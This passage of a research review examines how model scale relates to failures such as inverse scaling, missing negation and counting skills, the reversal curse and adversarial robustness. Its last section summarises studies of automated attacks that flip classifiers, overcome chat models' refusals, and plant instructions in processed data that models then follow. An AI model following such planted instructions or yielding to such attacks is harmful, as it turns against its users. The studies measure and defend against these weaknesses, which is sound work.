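Because larger models often train on more data, a comparison between sizes may not show which of the two causes the decline. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities*, separated them by testing saved versions of the eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested each model at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens, on two versions of TruthfulQA and the ten contest tasks with multiple-choice answers. For each task they fitted

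accuracy = a + b × log(parameters) + c × log(tokens) + d × log(parameters) × log(tokens)

after putting all the variables on a common scale. A negative c means that accuracy falls as training continues, and a negative d means that it falls faster in larger models. All three slopes (b, c and d) were negative and statistically significant on five of the twelve tasks: both versions of TruthfulQA, changed quotations, bets and pattern breaking. The 12B model lost accuracy during training on eight tasks.

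In the copying task, accuracy generally rose with both parameters and tokens, but the 12B model, which had been among the best, got worse late in training. A developer who tests a model once and then continues training could miss such a decline. McKenzie and colleagues found similar declines in Anthropic models trained on up to 400 billion tokens. On several tasks, only the larger models got worse during training.

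A model's parameter count stays fixed during training, so size alone cannot explain these declines. But the regressions treat the 64 results for each task as independent, although eight come from each model, so the very small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. Michaelov and Bergen also chose tasks on which researchers had already found inverse scaling, and they do not claim that the pattern is general.

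### Long answers to ordinary questions

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) looked for inverse scaling in standard tests instead of specially written tasks. Hakim gave 1,485 questions on mathematics, science, reading and common sense to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 questions (7.7%), by an average of 28.4 percentage points, and the larger models did better on 715 questions.

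Hakim argues that large models do worse because they write too much and introduce errors along the way. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 questions to three small and four large models with three kinds of prompt. The ordinary prompt had no length limit. In the brief prompt, Hakim asked for under 50 words on mathematics, up to ten words on reading questions, and a letter with one sentence of explanation on multiple-choice questions. In the direct prompt, Hakim asked for only the answer.

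| | Ordinary prompt | Brief prompt | Direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | 40.2% | 66.5% | 61.7% |
| Small models | 84.4% | 81.3% | 69.5% |
| Small models' lead | 44.2 points | 14.8 points | 7.8 points |

With brief answers, the large models moved ahead by 7.7 points on 13 mathematics questions and by 15.9 points on 11 science questions. On reading questions, the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

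The experiment shows that the prompt affects these results, but it does not isolate the effect of length. The brief prompt for multiple-choice questions also told the model to give a letter, which the ordinary prompt did not. Hakim's scoring program marked an answer wrong if it could not find a letter or number, and it stopped every response at 512 tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that were easier to score. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly, but misreadings could be more common in long answers from large models.

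The choice of questions and models also inflates the improvement. Hakim picked questions on which large models had done badly with the ordinary prompt, so some of their scores would probably have risen with any new prompt. The four large models in the experiment were also more prone to long, wrong answers than the full group, and two of them had only 32 and 67 billion parameters. Hakim therefore treats the reduction in the gap as an upper limit.

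The figure of 115 questions is also uncertain. The study reports using 10 small and 11 large models to find them, but its list contains 19 models with up to 10B parameters and only four with 70B or more, all Llama models. With so few large models, one unusual answer moves their average on a question by 25 points.

### Inverse scaling in vision-language models

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, ran a much larger search with images. They tested 19 models from four families: six sizes of Qwen3-VL, eight of InternVL3.5, three of Gemma 3 and two of Molmo 2. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight standard tests, which the tests' makers had divided into subtasks such as organic chemistry or recognising landmarks. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

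The researchers compared every smaller model with every larger one in its family on each subtask, and counted the questions that only one of the two got right. In the Jigsaw subtask, the model sees a picture with a corner missing and chooses which of two pieces fits. Qwen3-VL 4B got 84.0% of these questions right, while the larger 30B-A3B model got 60.0%.

| | 30B-A3B right | 30B-A3B wrong | Total |
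|---|---|---|---|
| 4B right | 81 | 45 | 126 |
| 4B wrong | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The 96 questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't show which model is better. Of the other 54, the smaller model alone got 45 right and the larger model alone got 9 right, which gives the smaller model a net lead of 36 questions. Saxena and colleagues counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the subtask had at least 20 questions and the smaller model's net lead was at least five.

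They found 375 cases among 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Cases occurred in all four families and all eight tests. They were most common in BLINK, a test of visual perception that often uses several images, where they made up 14.4% of comparisons. Thirteen subtasks had cases in at least three families, including Jigsaw, organic chemistry, thermodynamics and autonomous driving. One of the thirteen, which asks about the same scene from different viewpoints, had cases in all four. Larger models did better in 74.8% of comparisons and led by at least five questions in 5,000 of them.

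### How many cases could be chance

A net lead of five can be strong or weak evidence. InternVL3.5 14B beat the 30B-A3B model by 5 to 0 on questions about photosynthesis. If the two models were equally good, the smaller one would win all five about 3% of the time. InternVL3.5 8B beat the 30B-A3B model by 25 to 20 at counting. If those two were equally good, the smaller one would have a lead at least that large about 28% of the time.

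Saxena and colleagues calculated this probability, called a p-value, for each of the 375 cases. It was below 0.05 in 133 of them. But they had picked the cases from the same answers they used for the test, and thousands of comparisons will produce some p-values below 0.05 by chance. So they applied a standard correction that aims to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results.

| | Significant cases of inverse scaling |
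|---|---|
| No correction | 133 |
| Corrected for the 375 selected cases | 54 |
| Corrected for all 10,434 comparisons | 16 |

The last row is the fairest because it corrects for the whole search. By the same standard, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons. The correction is strict for small subtasks, so there may be more than 16 real cases, but 375 is a poor estimate of the number.

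When Saxena and colleagues reran some of the strongest cases on different hardware with the same prompts, the net lead changed by up to 11 questions. A change that large could erase the lead in 259 of the 375 cases, where it was only 5 to 10 questions.

Recurrence across families is better evidence than the total, but it also depends on the threshold. In a subtask with 1,109 questions, a net lead of five is a difference in accuracy of less than half a percentage point, so large subtasks can recur easily. Four subtasks recur in three or more families when the threshold is 10 questions, and none do when it is 20.

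### Active parameters and differences in training

The 30B-A3B in the Jigsaw example is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, so by that measure it is smaller than the 4B model. However, Qwen3-VL 32B, which uses all its parameters, scored only 62.0% on Jigsaw, and Molmo 2 8B scored 58.7% compared with 79.3% for Molmo 2 4B. The larger models' lower scores therefore do not depend on the mixture-of-experts design.

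Without any mixture-of-experts models, 193 cases remained among about 5,550 comparisons, a rate of 3.5%, which is almost the same as before. Eight subtasks still recurred in at least three families. Saxena and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the larger model had at least twice as many active parameters as the smaller one. That left 239 cases among 8,214 comparisons, or 2.9%. The rate was 6.1% in the comparisons they removed, so the choice of size measure affects the count.

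Differences in training are harder to rule out as a cause. Models in a family can differ in their data, post-training and vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model. Qwen3-VL's two smallest models have a different encoder from the rest, and InternVL3.5's two largest have one roughly 20 times the size of the others'. But both models had the same type of encoder in 271 of the 375 cases, so encoder type cannot explain most of them. Gemma 3 uses the same encoder at all three sizes, and cases occurred in that family at about the usual rate.

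The full set of Jigsaw scores seems to reflect training more than size. From the smallest Qwen3-VL model to the largest, accuracy was 64.7%, 84.0%, 71.3%, 60.0%, 62.0% and 70.7%. The 4B model is unusually good, and the 235B model beats the 2B. Across all families, in 87% of the subtasks with a case, accuracy changed unevenly with size rather than declining steadily. Saxena and colleagues also compared only the smallest and largest models in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, and found 9 cases in 666 comparisons. InternVL3.5 1B did not beat the 241B model by five questions on any subtask.

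In some of the strongest cases, the smaller model did not have the skill either. One subtask asks whether a camera moved left or right between two pictures. In a repeat run, Qwen3-VL 2B and 8B both scored 51.9%, about chance, and the 32B model scored 24.1%. Because that is well below chance, the 32B model is probably detecting the movement but reporting the wrong direction, perhaps that of the objects instead of the camera. When asked to pick the real photograph out of four images, InternVL3.5 2B scored 23.5% and the 30B-A3B model scored 2.3%. Both results resemble those on the distractor tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, where small models guess and larger ones consistently answer a different question.

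Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in each case to reason step by step. The smaller model's median net lead fell from eight questions to zero. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, while the larger model now led by at least five in 101. Some of this change would be expected because the cases had been selected for extreme results, and some came from smaller models getting worse, which happened in 251 cases. Inverse scaling persisted in 42% of the BLINK cases but 8% of those from the main set of university-level questions, so reasoning seems to help less when the difficulty is in seeing the image correctly.

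## Skills that the training data leave out

Vision-language models learn largely from captions, and people rarely write captions to describe everything in a picture. Someone posting a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people behind the field. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that this reporting bias explains why models are weak at counting, spatial relations, negation and time, and why more captions of the same kind do little to help.

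### What captions omit

The argument is based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to be truthful, relevant, clear and no more informative than necessary. A writer following these principles would usually choose "a cat and a dog" over "a cat left of a dog", which is longer, makes the order seem important and leaves it unclear whose left is meant. The writer would also have little reason to say that a group of cats contains six, or that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots. If a boy has just thrown a ball, readers already know that it will fall.

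Kamath and colleagues measured these omissions by searching several datasets for words such as "left of", "before", "not" and "three". They checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, because a phrase such as "jeans under $25" matches a keyword but contains no spatial relation. The table shows the estimated share of examples that express each kind of information.

| | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
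|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions. The search for positions covered only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so the true share of spatial language is somewhat higher than 0.1%. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a figure of at most 0.7% for captions with a negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that such captions often did not match their pictures.

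Rarity is only part of the problem, since even 0.1% of LAION's 2 billion captions is about 2 million examples. CLIP learns by picking out the right caption for each picture from a batch of captions. The words "cat" and "dog" are usually enough to match "a cat left of a dog" to its picture, so a model can ignore "left of" with almost no increase in its training loss. It would need "left of" if the same batch contained a picture with the cat on the right, but ordinary web data rarely provide such pairs.

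### Larger CLIP models

Kamath and colleagues tested each skill with multiple-choice captions, using 412 pictures for position, 800 for negation, 507 for counting from two to ten, and 200 for whether a picture shows the time before or after an event. The table shows three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION. ViT-H/14's image encoder has about seven times as many parameters as ViT-B/32's.

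| | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 28.4% | 64.1% | 12.3% | 52.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between the smallest and largest of these three models, the number of correct answers changed by 19 for position and 14 for negation, which could be chance. For counting, it rose by 84. Counting is also by far the most common of the four skills in LAION captions. However, the counting pictures came from LAION. The researchers rewrote the captions to avoid testing memory, but the models may still have seen the pictures in training.

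The negation scores are far below chance because the models ignore "not". Each question offers four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red". Three are wrong because they name an attribute the object has, and the correct caption names one it lacks. A model that ignores "not" therefore chooses a wrong caption whenever it recognises the attribute correctly. Consistent with this, CLIP's negation score was roughly 100% minus its score for recognising attributes.

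The full scaling test covered 32 OpenCLIP models that varied in size, in the number of training pictures (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and in the number of examples seen during training (3, 13 or 34 billion, with repeats). As training compute increased, errors fell steeply on ImageNet but did not fall on position and time. Counting errors fell, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more compute if the trend continued. Negation errors fell very slightly and remained at about 87%. The researchers found the same patterns when they looked at model size and data size separately.

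Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that scaling laws are hypotheses and may fail at much larger scales. This caveat matters most for negation. PaLM's accuracy on negated text questions, for example, partly recovered in the largest model. A model that has just begun to respond to "not" could improve faster than predicted by a line fitted to models that ignore the word. For position, the curve fitted the data poorly, so it provides little evidence about much larger models.

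Adding captions translated into English from other languages did not supply the missing skills either. A ViT-B/32 trained with them scored 27.4% on position and 51.5% on time. Negation rose from 11.5% to 15.5%, but counting fell by 20 points to 23.3%. The researchers conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things, which could explain why scores did not improve, but not why counting got worse.

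### Models that generate answers

Generative vision-language models write an answer instead of matching a picture to a caption. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo have open training data. The companies behind the last three models in the table do not disclose the models' size or training data.

| | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.6% | 47.3% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
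| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 92.3% | 42.0% | 83.5% |

Nearly doubling LLaVA's size raised its position score by 24 points, so scale can greatly improve one of these skills. LLaVA's training data contain far more spatial language than LAION, which may have given the larger model enough to learn from. But LLaVA's data contain even more counting, and the counting score hardly moved, so how often a skill appears in the data doesn't fully predict whether size will help.

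The closed models score well, perhaps because they are very large, which is an objection to the reporting-bias argument. But better data could also explain their scores. Qwen2-VL provides some evidence for data or training methods, because it outscored GPT-4o on position and negation with only 7 billion parameters. Molmo 7B-D provides further evidence. Its training data include counting questions and the locations of objects in pictures, and it beat the larger LLaVA at counting by 35 points. These models also differ in other ways. None is newer than 2024, so their results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 get wrong.

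The size of the vision encoder may also matter. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) found that enlarging only the language part brought limited gains in spatial reasoning across three open model families. One large jump coincided with a switch from a 300-million-parameter vision encoder to a 6-billion-parameter one. Families with small, fixed encoders stopped improving early.

In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found better evidence that scale can help with negation. They turned 7,379 questions about images into negated questions with two options, such as "Who did not write this book?", and tested 20 models. LLaVA-1.5 again got worse with size, falling from 47.9% at 7B to 40.3% at 13B. Cambrian scored 55.7% at 8B, 50.3% at 13B and 59.9% at 34B. Qwen2-VL improved with each increase in size, from 53.4% at 2B to 57.2% at 7B and 72.7% at 72B. But the 72B model still scored lower than it did on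 the original questions (92.2%) and lower than people did on a sample of the negated ones (89%).

The researchers see a hint of U-shaped scaling, in which accuracy falls and then rises as models grow, and attribute it to two abilities that improve at different rates. Suppose a small model answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly and notices "not" 30% of the time. With two options, missing the "not" turns a right answer into a wrong one and a wrong answer into a right one. The model therefore gets 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%, or 38%, of negated questions right. A larger model that answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly but still notices "not" 30% of the time gets 34%. If it notices "not" 80% of the time, it gets 74%.

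Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, looked for errors that no amount of scaling removes. They tested 26 InternVL and QwenVL models with language parts of 1 to 72 billion parameters, using images of several resolutions, and fitted

error = e + A/Nᵅ + B/Rᵝ

where N is the size of the language part and R is the number of tokens that represent the image. The last two terms shrink as N and R grow, so e is the error that would remain in an unlimited model. If e is 0.2, for example, the model would still get a fifth of the questions wrong.

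They then tracked each question within each of five model series. In 30.7% of cases, average accuracy across sizes and resolutions was below 20%. In those cases, the probability of the right answer rose by 1.4 percentage points from the quarter of settings with the least compute to the quarter with the most. For questions that responded to scale, it rose by 23.9 points.

The skill a question required, such as counting or judging spatial relations, explained 37% of the variation in e, and the type of scene explained 8%. This fits the idea that some skills are missing from the training data, but Zhao and colleagues did not examine those data. Models of every size would also be marked wrong on questions with an incorrect answer key.

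### Asking annotators for what they omit

If people leave information out of captions because nobody asked for it, they should include it when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid crowdworkers to caption the same 100 COCO pictures under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, including PixMo, which Molmo was trained on. In the fourth, the researchers asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows the share of captions that contained each kind.

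| | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Number | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

The LLaVA and PixMo instructions ask for counts and positions, and their captions contained more of both, but hardly any more references to time. Even when annotators following the COCO instructions had to write at least 50 words, none of their captions contained a negation or a reference to time, though half contained a number and a fifth a position. Developers therefore have to know which skill is missing before they can ask for it. Language models also make errors as annotators. GPT-4, which wrote much of LLaVA's data, often gave wrong counts or confused left with right.

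The researchers could not afford to collect enough new captions to pretrain a model. Instead, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 26,000 examples, of which 9,000 were counting questions from an existing dataset called TallyQA. This made 39% of the data about counting, the same share as in the new captions. Counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data. (The paper also gives the starting score as 48.9%.)

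The gain over ordinary data is small, about 19 questions out of 507, and some of it could be chance. It is still more than LLaVA gained at counting from 7B to 13B, but the model remained almost 30 points behind Molmo 7B-D. The experiment also tests existing counting questions, not the new captions, and it does not test position, negation or time.

### Synthetic captions with negation

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tried a targeted fix on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, NegBench, has 79,000 examples in 18 variations, covering photographs, video and medical images. In one part, a model chooses among four captions describing what a picture does or doesn't contain. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption named an object in the picture, but 3% when the correct caption named only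 an absent object. Increasing the image encoder from 86 million to 307 million and then 632 million parameters did not improve accuracy on these questions.

The researchers generated training data from about 10 million captioned pictures:

1. Llama 3.1 listed the objects in each caption and suggested related objects that were probably absent.
2. An object detector checked which objects were really in the picture.
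3. Llama wrote three new captions per picture that mentioned absent objects, about 30 million in all.
4. For a second dataset, it wrote one correct and three incorrect captions per picture, about 40 million in all.

They fine-tuned CLIP on the first dataset with its usual matching objective. When they used both datasets, they minimised

total loss = α × matching loss + (1 − α) × multiple-choice loss

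where α sets how much weight the usual objective gets. The table shows results on COCO pictures. The two search columns give how often the right picture was among the model's first five results.

| CLIP fine-tuned on | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negation | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
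| Both negation datasets | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary captions alone accounts for 6.5 of the 9.8 points that CLIP gained in searches with negation. On multiple choice, ordinary captions made the model worse, so the gain there depends on the negation data. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to be more sensitive to word order, improved even more with both datasets, from 28.6% to 56.2%.

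The multiple-choice questions used in training have the same form as those in the test, so CLIP may partly have learned the format. Its score on ordinary search was also 4.6 points lower than after fine-tuning on ordinary captions. The right data helped far more than a larger encoder did, but even at the best scores, nearly half of the answers were wrong.

The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. ConCLIP, an earlier model, was trained on negated captions built from a template. It learned to represent all negated captions almost identically, whichever object was absent, and did no better than ordinary CLIP on the multiple-choice questions. Medical models also did worse when questions included a negation, even though doctors' reports often state what is absent. Performance dropped by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH, although CONCH specialises in tissue samples and the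 test used chest X-rays.

### The reversal curse

Text has similar gaps. Many pages about Tom Cruise say that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few start with her and then name her son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

The training objective explains why it need not. Suppose the training text says that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*, with the name first. Training minimises

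loss = −log P(description | name)

To answer "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?", the model must assign a high probability to the name given the description, P(name | description). *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the training sentence does not directly train the model to raise this probability. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on one direction does not favour the right answer over wrong ones in the reverse direction.

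Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The 175B model produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training, but almost never when the name had come first. The training data also included other facts in both orders to show that such statements are reversible, but this did not help, and neither did a dataset more than ten times as large.

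Model size made no difference. The researchers trained models of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters three times each, and the right name was not significantly more likely than a random one in any of the 12 runs. The models easily reverse the same fact when it is in the prompt, so they can make the inference but do not do so during training.

The evidence from real facts is less direct. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when asked about those parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The researchers did not know how often GPT-4's training data stated these facts in each order, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing information about private individuals.

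### Training on reversed text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. Plain word reversal turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which is little help when the model has to write the name in its normal order. One version of the method therefore keeps names intact. Another cuts the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the segments but not of the words within them.

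They fine-tuned two Llama-type models on invented facts like those Berglund and colleagues used. The table shows accuracy when the question reversed the order used in training.

| | Description given, name wanted | Name given, description wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 1.4B, names kept intact | 85.0% | 5.7% |
| 1.4B, random segments | 96.3% | 70.7% |
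| 7B, random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Here the targeted fix is clearly better than a fivefold increase in size. Keeping names intact did not help with descriptions, probably because the words in the descriptions were still in reverse order. The pieces of text kept in their original order have to be at least as long as the answer the model will need.

Real facts were much harder. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained 1.4B models and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. With ten attempts per question, the ordinary model succeeded 3.9% of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4%. Both processed 2 trillion tokens, but the reverse-trained model saw only half as much distinct text. On standard tests, the random-segment model averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary model and 47.5% for one trained only once on the smaller set of text.

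### Reversed questions in newer models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the preceding text and asking it to continue it or answer a question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when questions followed the original order and 74% when they reversed it. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2.

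A larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily recall them better. As Gemma 3 grew from 1B to 27B parameters, the share of facts it failed to store fell from 85% to 23%, while a growing share of its errors involved facts it had stored but could not recall. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored.

Reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned the link in both directions and only had trouble retrieving it. But when the right name is among the options, a model could also answer by going from each name to what it knows about that person, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning could help in the same way if the model thinks of candidate names and checks them. Facts on Wikipedia may also appear in the opposite order elsewhere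 in the training data, so the smaller gap does not show that newer models have overcome the reversal curse.

In controlled tests reported in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models given ordinary next-token training still answered almost no reversed questions correctly, even when most other facts appeared in both directions. They compared this with masking, which trains a model to fill in hidden words. Gemma 3 4B was trained on sentences with some words hidden, each followed by the complete sentence, and then correctly answered 45.0% of reversed questions about invented celebrities. BERT-Large, which has only 340 million parameters but always learns by filling in hidden words, correctly answered 86.4%.

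Masking worked only if it sometimes hid the name that answered the reversed question. Otherwise, accuracy fell to 0%. In the trained models, the representation of a fact also remained far from that of its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate facts instead of learning that one implies the other.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) traces the failure to inconsistent representations of the same concept, for example when a person is the subject of one sentence and the object of another. The paper's new model designs overcame the curse in experiments, but they relied on advance information, either where the concepts were in a sentence or that every name referred to a different concept. The paper describes the underlying problem as far from solved.

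## Inputs designed to cause errors

The reversal curse and weak counting come from gaps in the training data. An attacker can also make a model fail at a task it has learned well, by searching for an input that it handles badly. Suppose a spam filter classifies an email correctly with 99 out of 100 random additions to the text. That accuracy would be excellent against ordinary noise. But if an attacker tries 300 independent additions, the chance that none works is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker changes the answer about 95% of the time.

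If a larger model withstood 99.9% of the additions, an attacker making 300 attempts would succeed only 26% of the time, but one making 3,000 would again succeed about 95% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore only means that this attacker needs ten times as many attempts. A program that learns from earlier attempts can search faster. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of inputs that the model handles correctly before a deliberate alteration and wrongly after it. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much searching the attack involved.

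### Larger models without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues, whose full study appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, made the broadest comparison of language models by size. They turned Pythia models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models into classifiers with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of one task, then used an automatic search to look for a short piece of added text that would change its answer.

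The table shows three tasks for Pythia. The accuracies are the lowest that the smallest and largest models reached across repeated training runs.

| Task | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 86.1% → 95.5% | Falls from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Is an email spam? | 98.0% → 99.0% | Higher at 6.7B than at 124M |
| Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% → 96.0% | No clear change |

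Accuracy before the attack does not explain these differences. On the word-length task, the largest model was clearly more accurate than the smallest but no harder to fool. On the spam task, even the smallest model was almost always right before the attack, yet increasing the size from 124M to 6.7B parameters made the model easier to fool. These uneven results fit the universal law of robustness, under which a large model can be smooth but need not be.

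Size made less difference in Qwen2.5. It seemed to help with film reviews and with judging which of two chatbot answers was more harmless. It did not help with spam and had no obvious benefit for judging which answer was more helpful. Howe and colleagues note that they tested a narrower range of sizes in this family, and they suspect that its very large training set, much of it written by bigger models, reduced the differences between sizes.

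Robustness improved steadily with size in only one test, which used Qwen2.5's chat versions. These models can refuse harmful requests, and the attack overcame refusals less often in larger models. But the models had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it. The smallest model also refused only 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the 14B model.

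Studies of other attacks have also found mixed results on whether larger models are more robust. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested instructions planted in the data a model processes rather than given by its user. Qwen2.5 7B followed them 47.0% of the time and the 14B version 42.5%. That difference could be due to chance, since each model was tested on at most 480 prompts, and the 14B model also ran at reduced numerical precision. Llama 3.1 8B followed them only 27.1% of the time, although it was about as good at the ordinary task, so how the models were built or trained probably mattered more than their size.

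*Bigger Is Safer* provides more evidence that scale helps. Its attacks altered the solved examples in a prompt, and among models that could do the task, higher-capacity ones generally tolerated more alteration. Instruction tuning helped small models learn to use the examples at all, but it did not account for the trend. There were exceptions, and in one comparison a 3B model tolerated slightly more alteration than a 7B model, with scores of 0.60 and 0.57.

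### More searching against the same model

Model size has an uneven effect, but the effect of more searching is regular. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation for every model size and kind of search. They fitted

log₁₀(odds of success) = a × log₁₀(attack compute) + b

where the odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate. If a is 0.5, a hundred times as much computation multiplies the odds by ten. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time would then succeed about 9% of the time. A smaller a means that extra searching gains the attacker less.

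Extra search effort usually gained less against larger models, but there were exceptions. With the strongest search, model size made almost no difference to this gain on the word-length task. With another kind of search, extra effort gained more against larger spam classifiers in both model families.

These comparisons measure attack compute as a fraction of pretraining compute. Pretraining a 10-billion-parameter Pythia model takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs, and a 10-million-parameter one takes a thousandth of that. Each attempt on the larger model also takes about a thousand times as much compute, because the attacker has to run the model to see whether the attempt worked. The same fraction therefore allows about the same number of attempts at either size. In absolute terms, attacking a larger model always takes more compute. Howe and colleagues had to estimate the pretraining compute for each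 size of Qwen2.5, so those fractions are less certain.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training uses the attacker's search to produce training examples. Howe and colleagues repeated these steps:

1. They searched for text that would fool the current version of the model and added 200 newly altered examples to a pool.
2. They drew 1,000 training examples from this pool and from the 20,000 original ones. The first round had 200 altered examples, and from the fourth round on there were 800.
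3. They trained the model on these examples and saved a copy for testing.
4. They made the search more thorough and started again with the updated model.

The search has to start again each round because text that fooled the previous version of the model may not fool the updated one. When the pool held more than 800 altered examples, the researchers favoured recent ones and those that were hardest for the model.

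On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, which required only 1,000 newly altered examples. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

Adversarial training clearly did more than scale to fix this failure. Scale also brought attack success below 20% on film reviews, but only after a roughly 1,500-fold increase in parameters, and against an attack that searched for only 10 steps. Models in the first rounds of adversarial training were resisting a much stronger attack, which used 128 steps.

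Before adversarial training, a search using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute found an input that caused an error on spam about half the time. Adversarial training cut that to under 10% using only 0.001% of pretraining compute, about as much as ten such searches, each on a single email.

### Fewer rounds but more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, so they were more sample-efficient. But they were less compute-efficient, because each round took much more compute. Suppose a 10B model needs four rounds and a 100M model needs twelve. If each round takes 100 times as much compute for the larger model, it uses 400 units in total compared with the smaller model's 12, or about 33 times as much, despite training on fewer examples.

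Which measure matters depends on what is scarce. A developer who pays people to write difficult examples would care about sample efficiency. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, a program found the examples, so computation was the main resource used, and a small model needed less of it to become robust. That helps only if a small model can do the job. All of the classifiers could do the simpler tasks, but a developer who needs a large model's abilities has to use the extra computation to make that model robust.

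These results only partly fit the expectation that adversarial training works better in larger models. If larger models started out more robust, they kept that lead but did not widen it.

### Altered text in a new position

Developers seldom know which attack they will face, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks not used in training. Robustness carried over to a longer version of the search used in training. It also carried over to a different, weaker search, by about the same proportion at every model size.

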